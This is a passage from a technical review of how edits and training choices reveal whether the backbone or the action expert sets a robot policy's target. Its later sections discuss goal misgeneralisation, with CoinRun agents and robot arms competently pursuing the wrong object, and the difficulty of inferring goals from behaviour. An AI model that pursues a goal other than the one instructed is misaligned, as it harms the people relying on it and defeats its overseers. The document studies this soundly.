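Backbone edits can also change how a robot moves without changing its target. Häon and colleagues used the value vectors described earlier, the fixed vectors that a feed-forward layer adds up. They selected vectors whose top tokens matched a word such as "slow" and set their strengths to a fixed value while the robot ran. They steered OpenVLA and π0-FAST, neither of which has a separate action expert.

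One experiment with OpenVLA compared "fast" and "slow" vectors on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. The fast vectors produced about 28 per cent more gripper displacement on average. Vectors for "up" moved the arm more when they came from the second half of the layers than when they came from the first.

On a physical UR5 arm running π0-FAST, researchers strengthened six vectors at a time and recorded ten rollouts per condition. The "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" vectors the smallest predicted steps, while random vectors made little difference. The "high" and "fast" vectors had no clear effect either. The fine-tuning data included low, medium and high lifts under a single instruction, so the "low" vectors may have selected a way of lifting that the policy had already learned. The speed test was less direct than the height test because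 the arm always executed the unedited movement, and the researchers only compared it with what the edited policy would have done.

Buurmeijer and colleagues edited π0.5's backbone and left the action expert alone. They first fit a linear probe, which they call an observer, that predicts some feature of the behaviour from the average of a layer's token states $x$. The feature could be the height of a lift or which of two objects the robot will take. If the prediction $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$ falls below the desired minimum $\xi_{\min}$, they add the smallest change that corrects it,

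$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2},$$

to every token. With $W = (3, 4)$, a prediction of 0.2 and a minimum of 0.8, the change is 0.6 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.072, 0.096). It raises the prediction by 3 × 0.072 + 4 × 0.096 = 0.6, exactly as much as needed. If the prediction is already in range, nothing changes.

They then counted how often the robot made the preferred choice, in per cent:

| Preferred choice | Rollouts per method | Unedited | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Minimal edit |
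|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 100 | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 50 | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not fork, for a blender | 50 | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 50 | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The first two rows concern how the robot grasps. The last two concern its target, and they are the clearest case of a backbone edit changing which object the robot takes. However, the unedited policy took each object about half the time, so the edit did not have to overcome a strong preference. The results also do not show whether the edit selected an object or a location. If the banana was mostly on one side in the 50 rollouts used to fit the observer, the edit could have steered the robot to that side. Buurmeijer and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot handled the selected object, and did not evaluate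 the full blender or oven task.

The contrast between π0.5 and OpenVLA mentioned earlier comes from the conference abstract by Buurmeijer and colleagues. The current version of the paper no longer includes this contrast. It reports useful linear information in both kinds of architecture, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures.

### Edits inside the action expert

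Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, edited the backbone and the action expert of the same policy. They trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and on both parts of π0.5, then looked for features whose activity changed at recurring events such as a grasp or a release. They switched off one feature at a time and preserved whatever part of the state the autoencoder had failed to capture. Each feature had five rollouts per task across the four LIBERO suites. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen active features. The success rates, in per cent, were:

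| Edited states | Unedited | Event feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layers 0, 5, 11 and 16 | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

The collapse in the action expert does not mean that the goal is stored there. In the example Jin and colleagues show, the arm became unstable and ran out of time rather than heading for another object. Editing features selected for one task also did almost as much damage to a different task, which suggests that these features support movement in general. At layer 5, only about 150 of the expert's 1,024 features were ever active, with an average of 64 active at a time, so some of them may be needed for nearly every movement.

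The backbone is less robust than the single-feature results suggest. When Jin and colleagues switched off 16 random features together at layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8 to 8.0 per cent, while the other suites fell to between 53 and 77 per cent. Switching off 16 random features at layer 16 had almost no effect. LIBERO-Goal depends most on the instruction, so it may have fallen furthest because the layer 0 edit damaged the instruction's path through the early backbone, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

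Strengthening a feature can change how the robot performs a task without making it fail. At layer 5 of the action expert, multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised a bowl's maximum height by 6.1 centimetres on a LIBERO-Goal task, and all 30 trials succeeded. Another feature added 7.2 centimetres on a LIBERO-Spatial task, and all 20 trials succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the search for event-related features.

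Jin and colleagues also tried to change the target on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 to approach either red or yellow chips, and balanced the layouts so that the policy had to locate the colour. Suppressing features at the action expert's last layer moved the gripper farther from the requested chips but did not reliably control which colour it approached. They then tried value vectors for "red" and "yellow" in the backbone, with ten rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The same kind of edit reached 94 per cent for the glass bowl in Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiment, so its success seems to depend heavily on the policy and the task.

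Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) also trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They tested features by adding and removing them, according to Buurmeijer and colleagues, and labelled features by comparing their activity with video, according to Jin and colleagues. They also used statistics of this activity to classify features as general or memorised. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) similarly trains a classifier on hand-checked features, using measures such as how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active. The distinction matters for steering because strengthening a memorised feature might only reproduce a demonstrated movement. These statistics describe when a feature is active, so researchers still have to move the objects to find out whether the arm follows them.

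### Steering toward states from successful runs

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, used an edit to make policies better at the task they already had. They recorded states at one layer during successful and failed runs, and built a filter for each group. Along a direction in which the states have variance $\lambda$, the filter keeps the fraction

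$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha^{-2}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how selective it is. They then combined the filters to keep directions that vary in successful runs but not in failed ones.

Take $\alpha = 1$ and a direction with variance 9 in successful runs and 1/9 in failed ones. The two filters keep 0.9 and 0.1 of it. The method reverses the second value to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and combines the two:

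$$\left(\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.9} - 1\right)^{-1} \approx 0.82 .$$

The combined filter scales a direction with variance 9 in both groups by $(1/0.9 + 1/0.1 - 1)^{-1} \approx 0.10$, nearly removing it. The policy then uses a mixture of the original and filtered states. Because such a filter can only shrink parts of the state, it could change the relative strength of two targets that the state already represents, but it could not add a missing target.

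The researchers tested π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, which has no language-model backbone. They fitted the filters on 15 runs per task and evaluated them on 30 new runs in simulation. Average success rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on a real arm, which was tested on three tasks with 15 trials each. The method also beat adding a single direction, steering with sparse autoencoders, and fine-tuning on the same 15 runs. For LIBERO and MetaWorld, the researchers used early checkpoints because fully trained policies failed too rarely, so the gains there are partly due to unfinished training.

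Miao and colleagues argue that the action expert is the bottleneck, because its states contain task knowledge that it does not fully use when generating movements. Their results are compatible with this, but an edit in the expert can also compensate for an error made in the backbone. The gains for π0-FAST can't support the claim, since that model has no separate action expert.

### What a successful edit proves

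Sorted by the edited part and by what changed, the results are:

| Study | Edited part | Target | Manner or success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | π0 backbone, instruction tokens | changed, to a remembered place | – |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | π0.5 backbone, all tokens | changed, between two objects | lift height, type of grasp |
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA and π0-FAST, no separate expert | not tested | speed, lift height |
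| Jin and colleagues | π0.5 action expert | no reliable control | lift height |
| Miao and colleagues | action expert, or the single network of π0-FAST | not tested | higher success on the given task |

The pattern favours the view that the backbone selects the target, but a successful edit shows only that a feature can set the target, not that it normally does. Suppose the arm goes to the banana whenever $5p + q$ is positive, and in ordinary runs $p$ stays at zero while $q$ varies. An experimenter who raises $p$ enough can send the arm to the banana every time, even though $p$ never affected the target in ordinary runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues' edit is less open to this objection, because they derived its direction from differences between unedited runs. Even so, the direction could reflect a by-product of the choice, one that later layers happen to respond to.

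Removing a feature tests whether the policy needs it. Jin and colleagues removed features from π0.5's backbone and found no single one that ordinary success depended on, perhaps because several features carry the same information. They did not remove the directions that Li or Buurmeijer and colleagues had used to change the target.

These experiments also do not rule out a similar influence from the action expert, because Li and Buurmeijer and colleagues made no edits there. Jin and colleagues tried to control the choice of colour from each part of one policy and failed in both, but they used a different method for each, so the comparison gives little evidence about which part matters more.

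None of the studies shows that an edit can set a target that the arm will follow to a new location. Li's edits sent the arm to old locations even when the named object was elsewhere. Buurmeijer and colleagues report no test with the selected object in a location absent from the demonstrations. Miao and colleagues come closest in one respect, because their RoboCasa tests used new kitchen layouts and object positions in every episode, but the instruction set the target and the edit only helped the robot reach it.

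## What does the action expert itself contribute to the choice of target?

A neutral action expert would produce whatever movement its inputs specified, with no bias of its own toward particular targets. Most of the successful edits described so far changed the backbone, so they don't show whether the expert adds such a bias. Training experiments test this more directly because they control what the expert could have learned. In one, a network generated movements well without having learned anything about tasks, while in another, an expert learned to pick targets without any instruction.

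### A movement network that never saw a task

*Freeze, Share, Shrink* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that an action expert can be neutral in the choice of target. The paper studies Diffusion Policy, which has no vision-language model but generates a chunk of movements by removing noise step by step, much as a flow-matching expert does. Encoders process the images, the arm's position and, on LIBERO, the instruction. A conditioning network passes the result to a denoising network, which plays the role of the action expert.

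In the main design, the conditioning network works by modulation. For each layer of the denoising network it outputs a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which change that layer's states $h$ to

$$h' = \gamma \odot h + \beta .$$

Suppose a state in the denoising network is 0.5, and the arm goes to the spoon if the state changes to 0.8 and to the trash if it changes to −0.8. With a scale of 1, a shift of 0.3 sends the arm to the spoon and a shift of −1.3 sends it to the trash. The denoising network's own weights are the same in both cases.

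Training has two stages:

1. The denoising network learns to produce paths of the gripper, given only the arm's joint positions. It receives no images and no instructions. The training pairs need only forward kinematics, the geometry that gives the gripper's position for any set of joint angles.
2. The researchers freeze the denoising network and discard the old conditioning network. They then train new encoders and a new conditioning network on ordinary demonstrations.

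Anything the finished policy has learned about its tasks must therefore lie outside the denoising network. Zhou and colleagues compared this with training everything together, on LIBERO and on eight tasks from MimicGen, another simulated benchmark. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Denoising network | MimicGen, all trained | MimicGen, frozen | LIBERO, all trained | LIBERO, frozen |
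|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, modulation | 63.6 | 62.2 | 79.3 | 76.8 |
| Small feed-forward, modulation | 65.9 | 61.2 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Transformer, cross-attention | 60.4 | 19.4 | 76.4 | 5.9 |

The LIBERO-Goal results are the most relevant because the scene doesn't identify the task. The convolutional version succeeded in 74.5 per cent of episodes with the denoising network frozen, against 78.3 per cent with everything trained. The small version, with 5 million parameters instead of 244 million, scored 82.0 per cent frozen and 82.1 per cent fully trained. So one fixed network that had never received an image or a word carried out ten different tasks in similar scenes, depending on how the conditioning network modulated it.

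The frozen network might still have learned which places an arm tends to visit, since its first-stage paths came from the benchmarks' own demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the first stage with paths from DROID, whose robots performed different tasks in different surroundings. Success rose slightly, to 63.8 per cent on MimicGen and 78.3 per cent on LIBERO. So the network didn't need to learn the benchmarks' locations, but it did need to learn what movements look like, because a frozen network with random weights never succeeded.

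The failure of cross-attention matters more for VLAs. The researchers tried seven ways of conditioning the same transformer on MimicGen. When everything trained together, all seven scored between 56 and 64 per cent. With the transformer frozen, the best form of modulation stayed at about 64 per cent, while cross-attention fell from 61.3 to 19.8. In cross-attention, the weights that turn incoming information into queries, keys and values belong to the denoising network itself. Freezing them after the first stage leaves a network that has learned to read joint positions and can't learn to read images. (This comparison used a single random seed.)

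The experts in π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T also receive the scene and the instruction through attention. According to Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 uses a form of modulation too, but it carries the denoising time rather than the scene. These experts therefore have to learn from demonstrations how to use the backbone's features. They could learn a preference among targets in the process, but this doesn't show that they do.

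Zhou and colleagues limit their claim similarly. They didn't test a VLA or a physical robot, and they don't say that the frozen network contributes little, since a capable conditioning network may compensate for what the frozen one lacks. The success rates also don't show that the denoising network is neutral when everything trains together, because a network with learned preferences and one without could get the same score on familiar tasks.

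### An expert that learns scenes before instructions

*APT* describes a method that trains the expert on scenes before it receives any instructions. The policy has a backbone with 2 billion parameters and an expert with about 100 million. In the first stage, the backbone stays frozen, and half of the expert's 20 layers learn to predict movements from images alone. Attention masks hide the instruction from both the expert and the backbone's image tokens, so the image tokens can't pass information about it to the expert. In the second stage, the researchers insert a new layer after each trained one, remove the masks and train on movements paired with instructions. The backbone can also train in this stage.

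A simulated pick-and-place test shows what the first stage adds. Each scene contains four objects, and the instruction names one of them and a container. The table gives success rates in per cent, where "new" means absent from the training data for this test:

| First stage without language | Expert's error trains the backbone | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
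|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| yes | yes | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| no | no | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| yes | no | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |

The first stage helped in every column, whether or not the expert's error reached the backbone. Reserving some of the expert's layers for language also helped. When all the expert's layers trained without language and the second stage added no new layers, success on new objects was 56 per cent instead of 74.

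This result is surprising because the visual shortcut is itself a policy that predicts movements from images alone. *APT* offers a proof that the second stage avoids the shortcut. An expert that starts from the best image-only policy can reduce its error further only by using the instruction, so training pushes it to use it. But when scenes reveal the task, the instruction can reduce the error only slightly, as in single-stage training. If the proof's idea is right, the benefit must come from the order of learning, because by the second stage the expert already predicts what it can from the image, and more of the remaining error depends on the instruction.

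The expert's range of possible targets may also matter. One test used a scene with four cans and the unfamiliar instruction "Move any can to the bowl". A policy trained in one stage took the red can in 61 per cent of attempts and the black can in 36 per cent, leaving 3 per cent for the other two. The policy trained in two stages took each of the four cans at least sometimes, as did the language-free policy from the first stage. When the instruction named a can, both language-trained policies chose it more often.

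A simple calculation shows why an even spread could help. Suppose naming a can multiplies the odds that the policy takes it by ten. If the policy would otherwise take each of the four cans equally often, it takes the named can in 10 of 13 attempts, or 77 per cent. If it would otherwise take that can in 1.5 per cent of attempts, naming it raises this to only about 13 per cent. The factor of ten is invented, and the experiment covered one scene, but the calculation shows how an expert's preference could override an instruction that the backbone had processed correctly.

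The language-free policy is also the clearest example so far of an expert that chooses a target. Its backbone was frozen, had no robot training and could not pass on the instruction, so the expert had to turn a picture of four cans into a reach for one of them. Because the backbone produces the same states for the same picture, the variation between attempts probably came from the expert's starting noise. Flow matching can produce such variation from noise in principle, and the closely related method used here appears to do so in practice. This conclusion doesn't carry over to the finished policy, in which the backbone's states depend on the instruction and, in some versions, the backbone has also trained on robot data.

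Comparisons with π0.5 suggest that the finished APT policy is better at picking the right object. In the pick-and-place test with new objects in new surroundings, APT followed the instruction in 82 per cent of episodes and π0.5 in 62 per cent, whether or not they completed the movement. In LIBERO-PRO tests that keep the scene but name a different object in it, APT with a trainable backbone succeeded in 12 to 62 per cent of episodes, depending on the suite, while π0.5 succeeded in at most 1 per cent in any suite. On a real arm, APT completed 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials and π0.5 completed 63.

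When one prompt combined two tasks on the real arm, APT completed both in 13 of 20 trials. π0.5 failed to complete both in any of its 20 trials, and the researchers classed every failure as an error in following language. In some of these failures, the arm put the objects for both tasks into the first task's box and then stopped.

π0.5 differs from APT in its backbone, its training data and the way it represents movements, so these comparisons can't isolate the expert's first stage. The four-way comparison in the table does isolate it, but counts only completed tasks. Some of the gain there may come from steadier grasping and placing rather than from a better choice of object.

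### Where changed instructions act inside the expert

Wulff and Cangelosi examined experts that had no such first stage. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much the attention output of each layer mattered to the predicted movement, in the experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models gave broadly similar results:

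| Change to the instruction | Example | Effect on the predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | weak |
| More general word | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" | weak |
| Reversed direction | "left" becomes "right" | strongest |
| Object absent from the scene | "mug" becomes "trombone" | weak |
| No instruction | empty text | strong |

In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first third of the 32 layers, and those of reversed directions stood out at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and again after layer 12, and those for directions peaked at layer 1. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while GR00T was more sensitive to nouns.

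The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are much less reliable, because attribution patching predicts the effects of real patches poorly in that model. For reversed directions, real patches at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 changed the error by about −0.05 to −0.35. The negative values mean that restoring the correct states brought the prediction closer to the demonstration, so direction words do matter to π0.5. Real patches at selected layers also supported the general finding that early layers matter most, but establishing the finer pattern in π0.5 would require more real patches.

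The strong effect of reversing directions may depend partly on the choice of tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi could reverse a direction only in instructions that contained one, so this comparison covers fewer tasks than the others. A word such as "left" may also matter more in those instructions than a noun does, for instance when it distinguishes between two plates.

In GR00T, reversing the directions in the instructions greatly changed the movement but hardly changed how the expert's states were arranged, as measured by CKA. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that direction words lie close together in the model's internal space, so a small shift is enough to change the movement. CKA could also have missed a larger shift. If one entry of the state is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", reversing every instruction flips the entry's sign in every example. The product of its values in any two examples stays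 the same, because both values change sign. CKA depends only on such products, so it can't detect a reversal that affects all examples alike.

In GR00T, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object changed the expert's states more than replacing it with a synonym did, but the two replacements had almost the same effect on the robot's movement. The extra change seems to reach the expert but largely disappear before it can affect the movement. This is what one would expect if the expert had a default target that it pursued when the words matched nothing in view.

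Other explanations are possible. The backbone may mark "trombone" as matching nothing in the picture, which would leave even a neutral expert with no new target. Many of the 10,000 moments also come from the middle of a movement, when the arm's position already shows where it is heading and the noun adds little. Naming a different object in the scene would be a better test, because the instruction would then call for a different movement that the arm could make.

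These results show how much the instruction influences the policy's predictions, but not whether the policy understands it, because Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right" and the policy correctly aims for the right-hand plate, its error rises, just as it does if the new word merely disrupts its prediction. A test of understanding would have to compare the prediction with a correct movement for the new instruction, or let the robot carry out the task.

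### Task information in the expert's states

*PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) used linear probes to track information about the task and the type of movement through the action expert of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA. After the first of 24 blocks, a probe on the movement tokens identified with 97.0 per cent accuracy which of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks the robot was performing. Probe accuracy for the type of movement rose more slowly, reaching 89.1 per cent at the last block. This order fits an expert that receives the task from the backbone and gradually computes how to perform it. But in LIBERO-Spatial the task can largely be inferred from the scene, so the probe may have identified the scene rather than a chosen target.

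The same study shows how much of the movement can be planned before the expert starts. Feng and colleagues trained a small module to turn the backbone's states into a rough plan, using recorded movements as a guide. A linear readout of this plan explained 87.8 per cent of the variation in the recorded movements, slightly more than a readout of the ordinary expert's last block (84.4 per cent). When the expert received the plan at its first block, average success on LIBERO rose from 97.3 to 98.4 per cent. The expert in such a policy could mainly refine the plan it receives, though Feng and colleagues didn't test whether the expert ever changed the target.

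For GR00T N1.5, we have evidence about movement but little about tasks. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) grouped similar internal states from 24 simulated tabletop tasks. Groups in the expert separated stages of an episode and the use of each arm more clearly than groups in the backbone did. To interpret the groups, the researchers had another vision-language model describe typical examples from each. Nearly all the descriptions were about picking up an object and putting it in a container, so they can't show whether the expert's states distinguish one target from another. The researchers also didn't alter the states, so even a clear grouping by task would not have shown that the expert uses task information.

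A neutral expert is therefore possible, but a separate expert isn't necessarily neutral. That depends on what it could learn in training and on how it receives information from the backbone. The injections by Grant and colleagues can't show whether π0.5's expert is neutral, because overwriting the expert's last layers comes close to replaying a recorded movement. Training two experts on the same frozen backbone, one with demonstrations biased towards the red can and one with balanced demonstrations, would be more informative. Both would receive identical backbone states for the same scene and instruction, so if they reached for different cans, the difference would have to come from the experts.

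## Can the split tell a misunderstood instruction from a wrong goal?

An action expert with its own preferences could cause a harmful act even if the backbone processed the instruction correctly. The split therefore helps narrow down the cause of a failure, but it doesn't settle whether the robot misunderstood the instruction or had a wrong goal.

Take an invented case. Someone tells a kitchen robot to put the sponge in the sink, and the robot picks up the knife. There are four possible explanations:

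- It misread the instruction, so that the backbone's states came out much as they would for "put the knife in the sink".
- It misperceived the scene and took the knife for the sponge.
- It moved badly, reaching for the sponge but catching the knife beside it.
- It competently pursued something else, such as whatever object lies next to the tap.

A robot that moved badly needs a different repair from one that pursues the wrong object. A steadier gripper would help the first, but it would make the second more reliable at picking up the wrong object, such as a knife. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about planning, that a policy that predicts the world better can get worse results if it plans towards the wrong goal.

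### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even when its training signal was correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

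To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two descriptions of the path $\tau$ that the agent took:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand formula averages over goals $R$ the policy might be pursuing, and the right-hand one averages over "devices" $d$, which are policies not optimised for any goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each goal or device. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and the agent description fits its paths better than the device description does.

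In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 when modelled as an agent and 30 when modelled as a device, where lower means a better fit. A policy that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so the device description fitted slightly better. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so it isn't a practical test for a robot with cameras.

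In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues give a broader definition that covers any kind of learning and doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. A model meets the definition if, in a new situation, it is capable of the intended task but fails to do it, and its behavior amounts to doing some other task well. "Capable" provisionally means that tuning the model to do the task would take engineers much less time than training one from scratch.

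### A wrong goal or none?

A policy trained by imitation never received a reward for reaching anything, so when it takes the object that demonstrators usually took in that scene, one could call this a habit rather than a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a reward, but the policy still has to meet the other conditions.

Some evidence suggests that policies are capable of the tasks they fail to do. On Fang and colleagues' real arm, π0.5 succeeded in just over half of its attempts after tuning on only two demonstrations of each alternative task.

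The other condition requires the policy to adjust its movements to reach the wrong target. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0.5 on LIBERO-Object by putting a different object in the requested object's usual place, then shifting the substitute by 10 centimetres. In all nine trials the arm followed the substitute, so the policy was using the camera to reach the wrong object rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

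Attributing a goal such as "the object near this spot" to π0.5 predicts its behaviour better than assuming a fixed movement does, at least over small distances. π0.5 missed most of the objects that Zhang and colleagues had moved more than 30 centimetres, so the case for attributing a goal weakens with distance. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it ties a goal to a particular setting. It seems fair to call this a wrong goal over small distances, but that doesn't imply that the robot would search for the object if someone hid it.

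Training that optimises an average makes such goals more likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises expected reward, but not training that minimises the worst expected regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result in any environment. Imitation also optimises an average, so rare scenes in which the requested object differs from the usual one have little effect on training. However, the paper's experiments use grid worlds, and standard methods for reducing regret didn't always find the policy that the theory requires.

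### One policy, three readings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we couldn't work out a robot's goal from its behavior alone, even if we knew exactly what it would do in every situation. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy, every reward belongs to a pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

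A robot that always takes the knife fits at least three descriptions:

| Planner | Reward for the sponge | Reward for the knife | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | takes the object with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | takes the object with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 1 | 0 | takes the knife whatever the rewards |

In the last row, the robot has the instructed goal but is very bad at achieving it. More observation won't show which of the three descriptions is correct, because the robot would act the same way under all of them.

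The natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines are enough to build a planner that ignores the reward, or to build a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that maximises it. Both pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. Reversing the sign is just as cheap. Define $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

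$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so any sensible pair has a twin with the opposite goal and almost the same length. (All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is much more complicated than these artificial ones. This is open to doubt, because the arguments for it are mostly qualitative and a complicated pair may still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy. But the reversed twin would remain even if the conjecture were false. To choose between the twins, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which goals are likely or how well the agent plans.

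Their main concern is a machine that tries to infer what people want. A robot's engineers are better placed, because they know the instructed goal and mostly need to predict what the robot will do. The ambiguity matters to them when they decide what to repair, because they should change the goal under the rational description and the planner under the indifferent one.

### Do known modules remove the ambiguity?

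Researchers can rule out some descriptions of a VLA by altering its parts, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't do. If the action expert were an indifferent planner, one that acts the same way whatever its goal, changing the backbone's states would never change the movement systematically. Chen and colleagues kept the camera image fixed and replaced the final-layer states that π0.5's expert reads with states for another instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the other instruction's task, with an average cosine of 0.44, against 0.18 for the remaining tasks.

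Their test on whole episodes gives weaker support. When states from another task replaced the original ones throughout, π0.5 ended nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 121. Neither policy ever completed the other task. In comparison runs with the original states, the arm never ended nearer to the other object, but an arm that was merely disrupted might do so about half the time.

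Even with full access to the policy, researchers have to choose how to label what each module computes. If raising some activity in the backbone sends the arm to the knife, one researcher can say the activity represents the knife's value, and another can say it represents a penalty and that the action expert seeks penalties. Both describe the same computation, so no experiment could decide between them. The disagreement is harmless if they make the same predictions.

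Treating the backbone as the goal and the expert as the planner assumes not only a sign but also that the expert has no preferences, which needs evidence from the particular network. The language-free expert in *APT* chose among four cans without any instruction, and Häon and colleagues found movement information throughout the backbone. The earlier re-coding argument also shows that the choice of target can move from one part to the other without changing behaviour.

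CoinRun shows that a module's official role can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and so would probably be the first place to look for the agent's goal. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, with or without a coin there, so its values would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. There is even less reason to treat a VLA's backbone as the goal module, since imitation doesn't train it to estimate the value of anything.

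### How researchers have sorted real failures

Several groups have classified VLA failures by watching recordings, with very different results. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports 180 failures and most often attributes them to bad movement. Errors before or during the grasp made up 32 per cent, and badly timed releases or placements made up 18 per cent. Mismatches with the instruction made up 10 per cent, and gaps in language grounding 6 per cent.

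*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) instead attributes about half of the failing instructions to misunderstanding, for both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and nearly a quarter to perception. It used 90 simulated tasks absent from the policies' fine-tuning data, which may explain part of the difference. The labels also depend on how the instruction is worded. If the robot takes the wrong object, the failure counts as misunderstanding when the instruction described the target by its relative position, and as a perception failure when the instruction named it directly. The failure with the knife in the invented case would therefore count as perception, whatever happened inside the network.

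*In-Context VLA* (2026) assigns each failure to the earliest stage responsible for it: perception, grounding or control. If a robot perceived the scene correctly and moved well towards the wrong object, the failure would count as a grounding error, whether the robot had misread the instruction or was pursuing a different goal.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores choice and movement separately. An Intent Score measures whether the robot attempts what it was instructed to do, and an Execution Score measures whether it physically completes the step. Most of the training scenes support 16 different tasks, so the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. π0.5 averaged 55.7 per cent for intent and 53.0 per cent for execution, which suggests that it usually completed the movement once it had chosen correctly.

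On spatial relations, π0.5's intent score fell from 99.1 per cent in the familiar layout to 45.5 per cent after the objects swapped places, and π0's fell from 98.2 per cent to zero. The instructions stayed the same, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the drop. π0.5 did use the instructions in the familiar layout, because it scored only 16.0 per cent there when the instruction was empty. It isn't clear from the scores whether the policies misperceived the new layout or moved the arm to a remembered location.

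Guo and colleagues then asked the backbones 20 questions about objects, colours and positions in one family of scenes. PaliGemma answered one correctly, the pretrained π0.5 two and the fine-tuned π0.5 three. When the fine-tuned backbone answered correctly, the robot still did the wrong thing in about half of the episodes. Guo and colleagues infer two faults, poor understanding of the scene and a failure to act on what the backbone understands. The evidence for the second fault is weak because it comes from only three correct answers. The low scores may also partly reflect difficulty answering questions, since a network can use information to guide an arm without being able to express it in words.

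*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) guards against that problem in world-action models, which combine control with predictions of how the scene will change. Its diagnostic separates errors of interpretation from badly formatted answers, and uses questions whose answers depend only on the instruction. The paper compares answers based on text alone with answers based on text and images. When the images came without a description of the camera's orientation, four answers reversed a "right" instruction, so a model can read a sentence correctly and still misapply it to a picture.

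A policy can also fail when it is built on a backbone that understands the scene well. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of Guo and colleagues' 20 questions. But when they combined it with a GR00T-style action module and trained the resulting policy on these scenes, the policy's intent score fell from 67.9 to 6.3 per cent after the objects changed places.

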